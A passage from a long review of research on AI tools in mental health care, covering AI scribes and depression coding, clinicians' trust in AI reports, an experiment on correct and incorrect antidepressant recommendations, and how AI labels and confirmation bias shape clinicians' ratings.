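The published paper is more cautious than the 2025 preprint, which was titled *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness*. The journal version replaced "enhances" with "linked to" and changed the conclusion to say that such tools "may be associated with" differences in clinicians' experience. In a summary on the company's website, Mircea and colleagues keep the old title and state that the product "improves clinician wellbeing". The study was a one-time survey that compared different patients, so it supports only the journal's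 wording.

The journal abstract still overstates the role of workload. It says that workload magnified the associations, but the results show a significant difference by workload only for task performance. Practitioners who received AI reports for a larger share of their patients did report larger differences on all three measures.

### More symptoms in the notes, fewer diagnosis codes

An ambient AI scribe, like the app tested in Berlin, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a survey of general practitioners, about 43% after weighting currently used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. Even a scribe that never suggests a diagnosis could affect decisions, because it takes over the writing that clinicians would otherwise do while thinking about the patient.

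*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from 20,302 adults' annual check-ups in two Massachusetts health systems. All the patients had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The researchers compared four groups of about 5,075 notes each, matched on patients' age, sex, race and previous diagnosis of depression. An AI scribe drafted the first group, and a remote human scribe wrote the second. Clinicians wrote the other two groups without a scribe, one during the same period and one in the year before the AI scribes arrived.

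GPT-4o then read each note and scored the symptoms in it from 0 to 10 in six domains of mental functioning, such as negative emotion, cognition and arousal. The AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. Castro and colleagues had expected more documentation of symptoms to go with more treatment, but found the reverse:

| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
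|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-emotion score (0–10) | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Depression code at the visit | 8.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Any antidepressant prescription | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| New antidepressant prescription | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Behavioural health referral | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Any code, antidepressant or referral | 13.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 15.9% |

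The last row shows the study's combined outcome. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, including previous depression, its odds were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without a scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Human scribes made no clear difference (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). The p-value for AI scribes, estimated from the confidence interval, is about 0.008, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but slightly above the 0.005 that Castro and colleagues calculated was needed to account for multiple comparisons.

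The Psychiatric News headline *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026) overstates the findings. AI-scribed visits included 157 fewer depression codes than unscribed visits in the same period, a statistically significant difference. They also included 42 fewer antidepressant prescriptions and one more referral, but neither difference was statistically significant.

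The missing codes also may not mean that clinicians missed new cases of depression. The study's table counts any depression code entered at the visit, including codes for long-standing illness, although the abstract mentions "new diagnosis". Patients with a previous depression diagnosis had about 21 times the odds of the combined outcome. Few patients had serious symptoms on the day of the visit. The average PHQ-9 score was 1.2 out of 27, and only 5% scored 10 or more, the study's cut-off for at least moderate depression.

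The symptom scores measure what the notes contain, not how ill the patients were. PHQ-9 scores were almost identical in the four groups, so the patients with AI-scribed notes probably weren't more depressed. Length alone doesn't explain the higher symptom scores of the AI-scribed notes, since the human scribes' notes were longer. An AI scribe may record passing remarks that a person would leave out, or put remarks in clinical language that GPT-4o rates as more severe. Castro and colleagues did not compare the notes with recordings. If some of the extra symptoms were trivial or wrong, clinicians were right not to act on them.

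### Why the codes might be missing

An omission error is one possible explanation. Castro and colleagues suggest that automated note-taking may make clinicians less active, and compare this to pilots losing proficiency after the arrival of autopilot. A doctor who types "low mood, poor sleep" may start to consider depression, while a scribe can record the same words without her thinking about them. On this account, the symptoms were in the note, but nothing drew her attention to them when she decided what to do.

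Part of the gap arises because fewer patients in the AI-scribe group had a recent history of depression. Despite the matching, 17.1% had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 19.6% in the unscribed group from the same period. Roughly estimated from the unscribed group's results and an odds ratio of 21, about 59.5% of patients with an earlier code had the combined outcome, against 6.4% of the others. At those rates, the AI-scribe group would have had about 785 visits with the outcome, compared with 855 in the unscribed group, but it had 708. The difference in past depression therefore accounts for just under half of the raw gap, and the adjusted odds ratio of 0.83 reflects the rest.

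Adjustment can't remove differences that the researchers didn't measure. They identified AI-scribed visits by a record of the patient's consent, so patients who refused were not in that group. People who expect to discuss something painful may be more likely to refuse. Clinicians may also turn the scribe off for such conversations.

The health systems introduced the scribes gradually and unevenly, and the doctors who started early may always have entered fewer depression codes than their colleagues. Castro and colleagues had no data on individual clinicians, so they could not compare the same doctors before and after adopting a scribe, which would have removed stable differences between doctors.

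Recording habits could produce the same result without any change in care. A doctor who writes her own note might select the code for depression as she types her assessment. With a scribe, the text might already say "depression stable, continue sertraline", and she might sign it without adding the code. This would reduce codes but leave prescriptions and referrals roughly unchanged, which is close to what the study found. The preprint of *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a lower likelihood of "acting on psychiatric symptoms". The published abstract replaced that phrase with "documented management", a change toward this explanation.

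A general change in diagnosis or prescribing over time can't explain the gap in codes, because one comparison group consisted of visits without a scribe from the same period. New antidepressant prescriptions were significantly less common with AI scribes than in the year before, but they had also become less common at visits without a scribe, and the difference between the two groups in the same period was not significant. The human-scribe group makes it unlikely that coding falls whenever doctors hand over the note. But a human scribe may remind the doctor about a missing code, so this comparison doesn't settle whether recording habits explain the gap.

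The design therefore cannot distinguish an omission error from unmeasured differences between patients, differences between clinicians or a change in coding. The differences in treatment were small and non-significant, so a change in coding is at least as plausible as inattention. The 254 patients in the AI-scribe group who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 would be the most informative. If their doctors discussed and treated depression less often than doctors without a scribe did for similar patients, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than a missing code for someone who is well.

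### What clinicians say they trust

Interviews can show what clinicians look for in an AI report, but what clinicians say about trust may not match how they decide. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a focus group of eight Dubai psychiatrists who had just used an AI scribe for the first time, in consultations with trained people playing patients. Their account runs against the autopilot theory. Some said that without typing they could take a fuller history, including past trauma. They also liked that the draft marked topics they had not covered, such as forensic history, as not assessed. Such a prompt could prevent omission errors.

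Some psychiatrists worried at first that the scribe wasn't capturing everything, and one reported that it had described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. Another thought occasional mistakes were useful, because people would "over rely" on a scribe that was always right. One might write notes the traditional way when rested and would use the scribe mainly when work piled up, which is when there is least time to check its notes.

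The psychiatrists' reports of better interviews are weak evidence of better practice. The AI-assisted consultations always came second, so the psychiatrists had already practised with the scenarios. They also worked in a quiet simulation centre rather than a busy clinic.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on synthetic patient records. The model used questionnaire answers to estimate how likely each patient was to need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists wanted to see how certain the model was, and charts showed the spread of each estimate, with a wide spread meaning more uncertainty. The display also listed the answers that counted for and against each option, which the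 psychologists found similar to their own reasoning. They were willing to use the model for screening before an interview if safeguards such as suicide-risk flags were in place, but they did not trust it with riskier decisions. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

However, an explanation that resembles clinical reasoning can be wrong, and so can output that agrees with the clinician. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 people, including 20 clinicians, about software that infers mental states from phones, wearable devices and other sensors. They describe agreement with people's existing beliefs and experience as a dominant factor in trust, and warn that relying on it invites confirmation bias. Six of the clinicians said they would trust output that fitted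 their beliefs and experience, eight mentioned agreement with other trusted sources, and seven wanted evidence of accuracy and validation. Seventeen of the 20 were also researchers or developers, so they may have thought more about validation than most clinicians.

It is reasonable for clinicians to check AI output against what they already know, and doing so can catch an invented symptom. But if they use agreement with their own view to decide which reports to trust, they will misjudge reports in the cases where a second opinion is most useful. For example, a psychiatrist who is sure that a 34-year-old man has depression would distrust a report suggesting bipolar disorder, even if it was correct, and would trust a report that repeated her mistake.

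Some doctors imagine using AI output to support a view they already hold. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in early 2022 about hypothetical AI tools. One family doctor thought an on-screen warning could help persuade patients to accept more tests or a different medicine. Other doctors hoped for help that could change their own minds, such as reminders of questions they had forgotten to ask or a suggestion in a case they couldn't work out. They also feared that the tools would mislead them and expose them to legal liability. The doctors were responding only to descriptions of the tools, so their answers can't show whether they would recognise a bad suggestion in a case they found difficult.

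## Antidepressant choice with correct and incorrect recommendations

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave clinicians both correct and incorrect advice on choosing an antidepressant. Doctors often find the right one by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four. The researchers recruited clinicians online over two days in August 2019 and analysed answers from 220, all in the United States. Of these, 195 (89%) worked in psychiatry and most of the others in primary care. Clinicians in the group had typically been prescribing antidepressants for ten years.

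### Seventeen scenarios and a simulated system

Each clinician read 17 short scenarios and chose an antidepressant for every one. The scenarios reused five invented patients with different names and ages. Every patient had depression and had already tried one SSRI, the class of drugs that includes sertraline, without success. Each patient also had one problem that made certain antidepressants a poor choice, and another that seemed relevant but wasn't.

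In five scenarios, one for each patient, the clinicians got no recommendation. In the other 12, they saw a recommended drug at the top of a list of five drugs, with predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each one for three months or to stop early. The researchers made up these recommendations instead of using a real model, which let them control the errors. Eight were correct, meaning an expert panel had rated the drug among the best for that patient, and four were incorrect, meaning the panel had rated it among the worst. One incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

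Only the top drug changed between the correct and incorrect versions, and the other four were always reasonable choices. The top drug had a predicted 70% to 80% chance of continued use whether or not it was correct, so clinicians could not use that prediction to identify an incorrect recommendation.

A quarter of the recommendations had no explanation. Another quarter had a placebo explanation, which attributed recommendations to patients' diagnosis codes and gave no information about the case. Feature-based explanations highlighted four items in the patient's history that supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Heuristic explanations gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Two experts in psychiatric drugs compiled the rules.

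Five psychopharmacologists, with an average of 26 years in practice, set the reference standard. For each patient, they rated 24 antidepressants as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The most common rating became the drug's score, and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose.

### Why the AI made no difference overall

| | Mean score, 0 to 1 (95% CI) | Mean confidence, 1 to 5 |
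|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 (0.333–0.381) | 3.67 |
| Correct advice | 0.384 (0.365–0.403) | 3.65 |
| Incorrect advice | 0.299 (0.275–0.322) | 3.62 |
| All advice combined | 0.356 (0.340–0.371) | |
| Simulated system alone | 0.667 | |

Incorrect advice significantly lowered clinicians' scores, but correct advice did not significantly raise them. Overall, clinicians scored almost exactly the same with advice as without it. The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667, because its recommendation scored 1 in two thirds of the scenarios and 0 in the rest.

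The break-even formula from the first section explains the tie. Its simple version fits this experiment well because the scenarios drew their patients at random, so the patients were no harder on average when the advice was wrong:

p* = (0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299) ≈ 0.68

The system was right in 66.7% of scenarios, just below the estimated break-even point of 68%, so the small gains from correct advice and the larger losses from incorrect advice roughly cancelled out. The data are also consistent with correct advice adding nothing, in which case clinicians would avoid a loss only if the AI were never wrong.

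The formula also implies that a more accurate AI would have helped little if clinicians had responded to it in the same way. They would have scored about 0.376 with an AI that was right in 90% of scenarios and 0.384 with a perfect one, although they could have scored 1 by copying the perfect AI.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Under-reliance on correct recommendations was widespread. Accepting a correct recommendation scored 1, so a mean of 0.384 implies that clinicians chose a best-rated drug at most 38% of the time when one was recommended. The same mean implies that at least 23% of their choices were drugs the panel considered worst, although all five drugs on the list were reasonable.

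Clinicians scored lower with incorrect advice, which shows over-reliance. The published averages don't show which clinicians changed their minds, but they allow a rough estimate of how often it happened. The estimate assumes that clinicians who switched would otherwise have scored the average 0.357, and that the advice had no effect on anyone else. Switching to an incorrect recommendation then lowers the score by 0.357 points on average, and switching to a correct one raises it by 0.643. On these assumptions, clinicians switched to the recommended drug in about 16% of the scenarios with incorrect advice and 4% of those with correct advice. Both figures could be off by several points, but they are no evidence that clinicians followed the AI more readily when it was right.

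Clinicians rated correct recommendations as slightly more helpful than incorrect ones (3.52 versus 3.40 out of 5), but their confidence in their own choices barely changed. Those who accepted a poor drug recommendation felt about as sure as those who chose without advice, so doubt would not have prompted them to check.

### A persuasive list of four facts

The researchers also compared the four kinds of explanation. The break-even points in this table come from applying the formula to each pair of scores.

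| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.61 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 1.00 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.70 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.48 |

None of the explanations significantly improved clinicians' scores when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, clinicians who saw a feature-based explanation scored 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 they scored unaided. Scores in the other three conditions did not differ significantly from unaided scores after correction for multiple comparisons. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations do not solve over-reliance and can make it worse.

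The evidence that explanations did harm is weaker than the evidence that they failed to help. Showing that the feature-based explanation itself did harm requires comparing its score with 0.298, the score for incorrect advice without an explanation. The difference of 0.036 was not significant, and the published confidence intervals suggest that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The differences between break-even points are similarly uncertain. Later experiments with other explanations, covered in the section on keeping clinicians' judgement independent, provide more evidence.

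A feature-based explanation might mislead because it lists true facts about the patient without stating why they favour the drug. A psychiatrist who sees "hypertensive heart disease" highlighted beside venlafaxine may assume that the system took the condition into account, when the condition is the reason to avoid the drug. A prescribing rule gives her something to compare with the recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based version persuaded clinicians because it contained less information. They cite research in which people judged simpler explanations more probable.

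When the advice was incorrect, clinicians' average helpfulness rating was 3.48 for feature-based explanations and between 3.36 and 3.38 for the others, and the differences were not significant. The paper therefore doesn't support the statement in Jacobs's slides for a later talk, *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, that clinicians considered feature-based explanations more helpful.

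### Familiarity with machine learning

Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Accuracy also fell as familiarity rose, so the more familiar clinicians do not seem to have been better at knowing when to distrust the software. The correlation was weak, however (−0.188), with familiarity accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in scores.

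The most familiar clinicians may have been less accurate because they ignored the advice. Copying every recommendation would have given an average accuracy of 0.667, about 0.31 higher than choosing unaided. Following the advice in 34% of cases rather than 5% could therefore have raised a clinician's average by about 0.09. But Jacobs and colleagues don't report whether the most familiar clinicians were also less accurate in the five scenarios without advice. If they were, their use of the AI can't fully explain their lower accuracy.

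The other correlations are harder to explain by informed scepticism. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were also more confident in their choices (0.129) and rated the recommendations as more helpful (0.317), even though they followed them less. Some respondents may simply give high ratings on every scale. The most familiar group also agreed with the AI in only 5% of cases, which is odd because someone picking at random from the 24 rated drugs would agree in about 4%. Careless answers would produce a pattern like this, but experienced prescribers who ignored the AI should have agreed with it more often, since their own judgement would sometimes lead them to the same best-rated drug.

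The published p-values, all below 0.0001, make these correlations look more certain than they are. A correlation of 0.129 needs at least about 900 observations to produce a p-value that low, so the calculation must have counted each clinician's answers as separate observations. But familiarity varies only between clinicians, and there were 220 of them.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses. This did not depend on the physicians' attitude to AI or on how reliable they thought it was. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians with software that withheld its inaccurate predictions. With this software, clinicians new to AI undertreated more patients than they did when working alone,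 while those with AI experience did not. Familiarity, attitude and experience are different things, so these results don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect that clinicians who know more about AI will rely on it appropriately.

### Who took part, and what counted as correct

The researchers advertised on social media, including a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and asked people to pass the invitation on. Respondents received a $20 gift card. The researchers excluded 20 of the 240 people who finished, for reasons such as living outside the United States or having prescribed antidepressants for less than a year, but they do not report checking medical licences. About 44% of respondents called themselves very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for clinicians in 2019. The low unaided scores are another reason for caution, since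 a mean of 0.357 implies that at least 29% of the drugs clinicians chose without advice were ones the panel considered worst.

The researchers also excluded answers that named a drug outside the panel's list of 24. The published test statistics imply that they excluded 727 of 3,740 answers, or about 19%. The share was nearly the same with correct, incorrect and no advice, so the exclusions probably didn't distort the comparisons between them.

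Reusing the same five patients may have weakened the measured effects. The scenarios came in random order, so a clinician could see a case with a recommendation and later see the same case, under another name, without one. If she remembered the recommendation, it could have influenced her supposedly unaided answer.

Each recommendation in the experiment also carried the name of a different model, so that clinicians wouldn't form a general view of the AI's accuracy. This isolates the effect of each recommendation, but it leaves out the trust or complacency that a psychiatrist might develop after months with the same software. It also makes under-reliance easier to defend, because clinicians have little reason to set aside their own choice for a model whose accuracy they don't know.

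Deciding how far to trust each recommendation may not be realistic in a busy clinic either. The team held 14 design sessions with primary care providers for a follow-up study, *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021). According to Jacobs, none of the providers brought up trust in machine learning themselves. She advises designers not to make clinicians judge whether to trust the technology at every decision.

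The reference standard is less certain for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones. All five panel members came from the northeastern United States, and experts may disagree widely about the best drug. Three specialists ranked treatments for 50 invented patients with bipolar depression in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024), and their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.22 by Cohen's kappa. The panel for the antidepressant experiment may have agreed more, because bipolar depression is a particularly contentious condition to treat and ranking drugs is harder than sorting them into three grades. But one clinician quoted in Jacobs's slides described often having four or five drugs to choose from and "not any great reason to choose among them".

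Recommendations are also hard to judge by patients' outcomes. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a systematic review, reports response rates of about 42% to 53% under the usual trial-and-error approach, so a sensible choice often fails in an individual patient. Showing that recommendations help requires comparing groups of patients, as the PETRUSHKA trial of a prescribing tool did.

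A clinician who preferred a fair drug to a best-rated one may therefore have had good reasons, and some of the apparent under-reliance could be legitimate disagreement. The incorrect recommendations are harder to defend because they broke recognised safety or tolerability rules, such as the rule against giving a sedating drug to a patient with fatigue. The fall in scores with incorrect advice is therefore the experiment's most reliable result.

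### Newer advice, and a later test with family doctors

The experiment predates reports written by large language models. Its recommendations consisted of drug names, a few numbers and a prepared explanation, whereas a language model can write a different justification for every patient. In *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression*, Perlis (2023) gave GPT-4 ten vignettes from the same line of research, five times each. In 76% of the runs, its best choices included a drug that the experts considered optimal, but in 48% it rated a poor or contraindicated drug as good or best.

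Perlis compares the 76% with the result for clinicians in the earlier experiment, who he writes chose an optimal drug for 36% of vignettes. This comparison favors GPT-4, because it could name several best drugs while a clinician had to pick one. The 36% is the clinicians' mean score of 0.357, which includes half marks, so their share of optimal choices was probably lower.

GPT-4's explanations resembled the prescribing rules in the earlier experiment, but some of the rules it gave were false. It invented an interaction between SSRIs and the antibiotic amoxicillin. In another run, it correctly warned that the antidepressant bupropion can make seizures more likely in a patient who has had them, but still listed it as a good option. Clinicians could safely check a recommendation against the rules they saw in 2019 because experts had compiled them, but they can't assume that rules written by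 a model are as reliable.

Perlis and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-4 an excerpt from treatment guidelines for bipolar depression. With the excerpt, the model ranked the experts' top drug first in 50.8% of runs, compared with 23.4% without it. The excerpt did not significantly change how often the model's list of five drugs included a poor or contraindicated one (12.0% of runs with it and 10.8% without). More recent models may make fewer such errors. Neither study tested what clinicians would do with the advice.

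The closest later experiment is Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*. The researchers asked 420 US primary care physicians whether to prescribe an SSRI for depression or refer a patient for ADHD, then showed them a recommendation from a fictional AI and asked again. Unlike the antidepressant experiment, this one recorded each doctor's first judgement, but its questions had no correct answer, so it measured only the AI's influence.

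Doctors who disagreed with the AI changed their minds more often when it recommended treatment or referral than when it advised against it. Among those initially against treatment or referral, 67% changed their minds when the AI recommended it, compared with 18% when the AI agreed with them. Among those initially in favour, 22% changed their minds when the AI advised against it, compared with 5% when it agreed. Ryan and colleagues suggest that doctors may fear legal liability if they reject a recommendation to act. Only 27% of the doctors whom the AI had contradicted by recommending treatment said they would have decided differently without it, so many who changed their minds either didn't notice its influence or didn't want to admit it. A longer description of how the AI worked made no difference to doctors' decisions.

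## Psychiatrists and psychologists who discount AI advice

In the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, many primary care physicians gave up their first judgement when a fictional AI contradicted it. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice they should have taken. Two experiments in mental health examined what makes clinicians think less of AI advice, one by varying its supposed author and the other by varying whether it agreed with the clinician.

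### One patient, two labels

Maslej and colleagues (2023) recruited 83 psychiatrists and residents (doctors training in psychiatry) in Canada, 69 of them from one large psychiatric hospital. Most were residents with less than six years' experience, and most knew little about AI. The participants read the full clinical notes from four outpatient visits by an invented patient with moderate depression and social anxiety disorder. Each note came with a dashboard that graphed her symptoms, suicide risk and medication, summarised the note and recommended a treatment.

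The researchers randomly told some participants that AI had generated the summaries and recommendations, and the others that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them. The text was identical. Both groups saw the same planted errors:

| Visit | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct: continue the current medication |
| 2 | Correct | Incorrect: lower the dose, although Jane is still improving on it |
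| 3 | Incorrect: omits side effects and major sources of stress | Correct: add a drug to treat the side effects |
| 4 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Participants rated each summary from 1 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, how much of the important information it included, and how confident they would feel using it. They also rated how much they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane.

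| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI label | Psychiatrist label |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 |

Maslej and colleagues expected psychiatrists to favour the AI, but psychiatrists gave lower ratings to summaries and correct recommendations when these were labelled as AI-generated. For incorrect recommendations, the label made no significant difference. The evidence does not firmly support the abstract's conclusion that the label affected ratings of recommendations only when they were correct. A test of whether the label's effect differed between correct and incorrect recommendations gave a p-value of 0.079, above the usual threshold for significance. Ratings of the incorrect recommendations were also so close to the bottom of the scale that an AI label could not have lowered them much further.

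Participants may have preferred the human's summary because its author was the psychiatrist treating Jane, not simply because the author was human. That psychiatrist would know things about her that no software could find in a note, so trusting their summary more uses relevant information about its source. A third group, told that the author was a psychiatrist who had never met Jane, would have helped to separate the two explanations. Participants may also have been reluctant to criticise a colleague. Residents, who might feel that pressure most, showed no stronger preference for the psychiatrist's work, but the researchers note that this does not rule the explanation out.

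The label most affected ratings of a summary's usefulness, agreement with the recommendation, and confidence in using the summary or recommendation. It had a smaller effect on ratings of a summary's accuracy and no significant effect on ratings of whether the summary included the important information. Participants could check both of these qualities against the note. Maslej and colleagues suggest that people relied on a general impression of AI when they had no need to check the text, and relied on it less when they did check. This analysis was exploratory and made no correction for multiple comparisons, so further experiments are needed to establish the result.

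### Why faulty summaries lost fewer points

Psychiatrists marked down wrong recommendations much more than faulty summaries. The average rating fell from 3.37 for correct recommendations to 1.80 for incorrect ones, a drop of 1.57 points. For summaries, it fell from 3.60 for sound ones to 2.95 for faulty ones, a drop of 0.65. The AI label alone lowered a summary's average rating by 0.41 points, nearly two thirds of the drop from the planted faults.

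A recommendation to lower the dose of a drug that is working conflicts with guidelines that psychiatrists know well, and a psychiatrist needs only a few facts to judge it. A summary that omits side effects contains no specific proposal for her to judge. To notice the omission, she has to remember the full note or compare the two texts. She also has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the summary, and psychiatrists can reasonably disagree about that.

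The smaller drop might also be justified. The faulty summaries contained real but irrelevant details from the notes, so a psychiatrist could rate one high for accuracy and low for completeness, which would leave its average near the middle of the scale. A poor summary was also less dangerous in this experiment because the dashboard still showed Jane's symptoms and medication. On the third visit, the recommended treatment was for side effects that the summary never mentioned, which was a clue that the summary was incomplete.

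The experiment made omissions easier to catch than they would be in a clinic, because participants had the full note and were asked directly in a questionnaire whether the summary included the important information. A psychiatrist who opens a summary because she has no time to read the note can't check one against the other, and no one asks her whether anything important is missing.

### Low ratings and unchanged decisions

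None of the participants had to choose a treatment for Jane, so their ratings do not show what they would have prescribed. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians rated incorrect recommendations as less helpful, yet made worse choices after seeing them.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, measured both doctors' ratings of diagnostic advice and their diagnostic decisions. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but it was attributed to an AI in half of the study and to an experienced radiologist in the other half.

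The radiologists rated the advice significantly lower when it carried the AI label, while the other doctors did not. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group. Under both labels, doctors gave far more wrong diagnoses when the advice was inaccurate, and 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received inaccurate advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought of the advice.

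A psychiatrist who says she distrusts AI may therefore be no better protected against its errors than a colleague who likes it. The radiology result doesn't establish this for psychiatry, where clinicians have no image to check the advice against. But it is a good reason not to treat the lower ratings in the Canadian experiment as evidence that psychiatrists would have ignored the AI.

### Labels on text from language models

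The Canadian experiment described its AI only in general terms. Researchers have since tested reactions to text written by language models, but mostly advice and therapy conversations rather than clinical reports.

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, took readers' questions from a Swedish newspaper's mental health column and had GPT-4 write alternatives to the published answers. Forty psychologists and three psychotherapists rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them, then guessed whether each was by an expert or AI. They guessed correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. They rated GPT-4's answers similarly to the published ones for scientific quality and higher for emotional empathy. Yet the answers they believed an expert had written averaged 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, against 2.93 for those they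 attributed to AI. For emotional empathy, the averages were 4.12 and 2.42.

The researchers interpret these gaps as a bias towards experts. But the clinicians chose the labels themselves, so their opinion of an answer may have influenced the label they gave it. Someone who finds an answer cold may conclude a machine wrote it. That would also explain why the gap was widest for emotional empathy, a quality many people do not expect from a machine. Only an experiment that assigns the labels can show how much they affect ratings.

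*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pareek and Jain assigned labels to therapy transcripts. Eighty-four graduate students in clinical psychology rated three ChatGPT transcripts and three from real therapy sessions on empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. Without labels, they preferred ChatGPT's. They still did when the researchers swapped the labels so that ChatGPT's transcripts appeared to be human. That result alone is weak evidence that labels affect ratings, because the students had preferred the same transcripts without labels. Stronger evidence came when the researchers revealed the true sources and the students rated the human transcripts higher. However, the students may have marked ChatGPT's transcripts down partly because they had just learned that the earlier labels were false.

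Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. In *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), 111 people rated mental health replies from ChatGPT and human professionals, first blind and then six months later knowing the source. Knowing the source shifted opinion towards the human replies on authenticity, but not on professionalism or practicality. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people who correctly recognised the AI's answers still rated them above therapists' answers. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it higher when it was labelled as coming from an AI than from a radiologist.

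*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people who were not clinicians rated advice labelled "human + AI" as no more reliable than advice labelled "AI", and rated both about 0.3 standard deviations below advice labelled "human". If psychiatrists react in the same way, they may discount an AI-generated report that a colleague has carefully corrected as much as they discount an uncorrected one.

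These studies make it plausible that readers in mental health rate advice modestly lower when it is labeled as AI-generated, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the task and the readers. The content of the advice may matter more than the label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with non-clinicians, a nurse's name made advice somewhat more credible, but whether the advice felt intuitive had a larger effect.

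### Advice that matches the clinician's own view

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with information from a mock AI about assessment and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind), and varied the AI's recommendations between groups. Participants trusted and accepted the AI more when it agreed with their initial diagnosis and professional intuition. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it disagreed.

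Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They also see a benefit, because clinicians who do not simply defer to an AI may be able to correct its mistakes. However, their finding compares advice that agrees with the clinician's judgement with advice that contradicts it, and she can have good or bad reasons for doubting the latter. When the AI agrees with her, she would have given the same answer without it, so the difference in trust is more informative than the difference in acceptance.

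Psychologists look for information that confirms their diagnosis even when no AI is involved. Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 149 licensed psychologists to rank four possible diagnoses for a written case. The psychologists could then see either information that would support their top-ranked diagnosis or information that would count against it, and 92% chose the supporting information. In a second experiment, 131 psychologists made three such choices in a row, and 90%, 84% and 77% did so.

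The practitioners interviewed for *There is a Place for it* wanted AI in diagnosis only to validate and support their own judgement. An AI used strictly in that way can't correct their mistakes. In the earlier example, a psychiatrist choosing between two diagnoses is right in 66% of cases, and an AI that makes independent errors is right in 80%. They disagree in about 40% of cases, and the AI is right in 67% of those. If she accepts the AI's answer only when it matches hers, she never changes her answer and her accuracy stays at 66%, whereas always following the AI would raise it to 80%.

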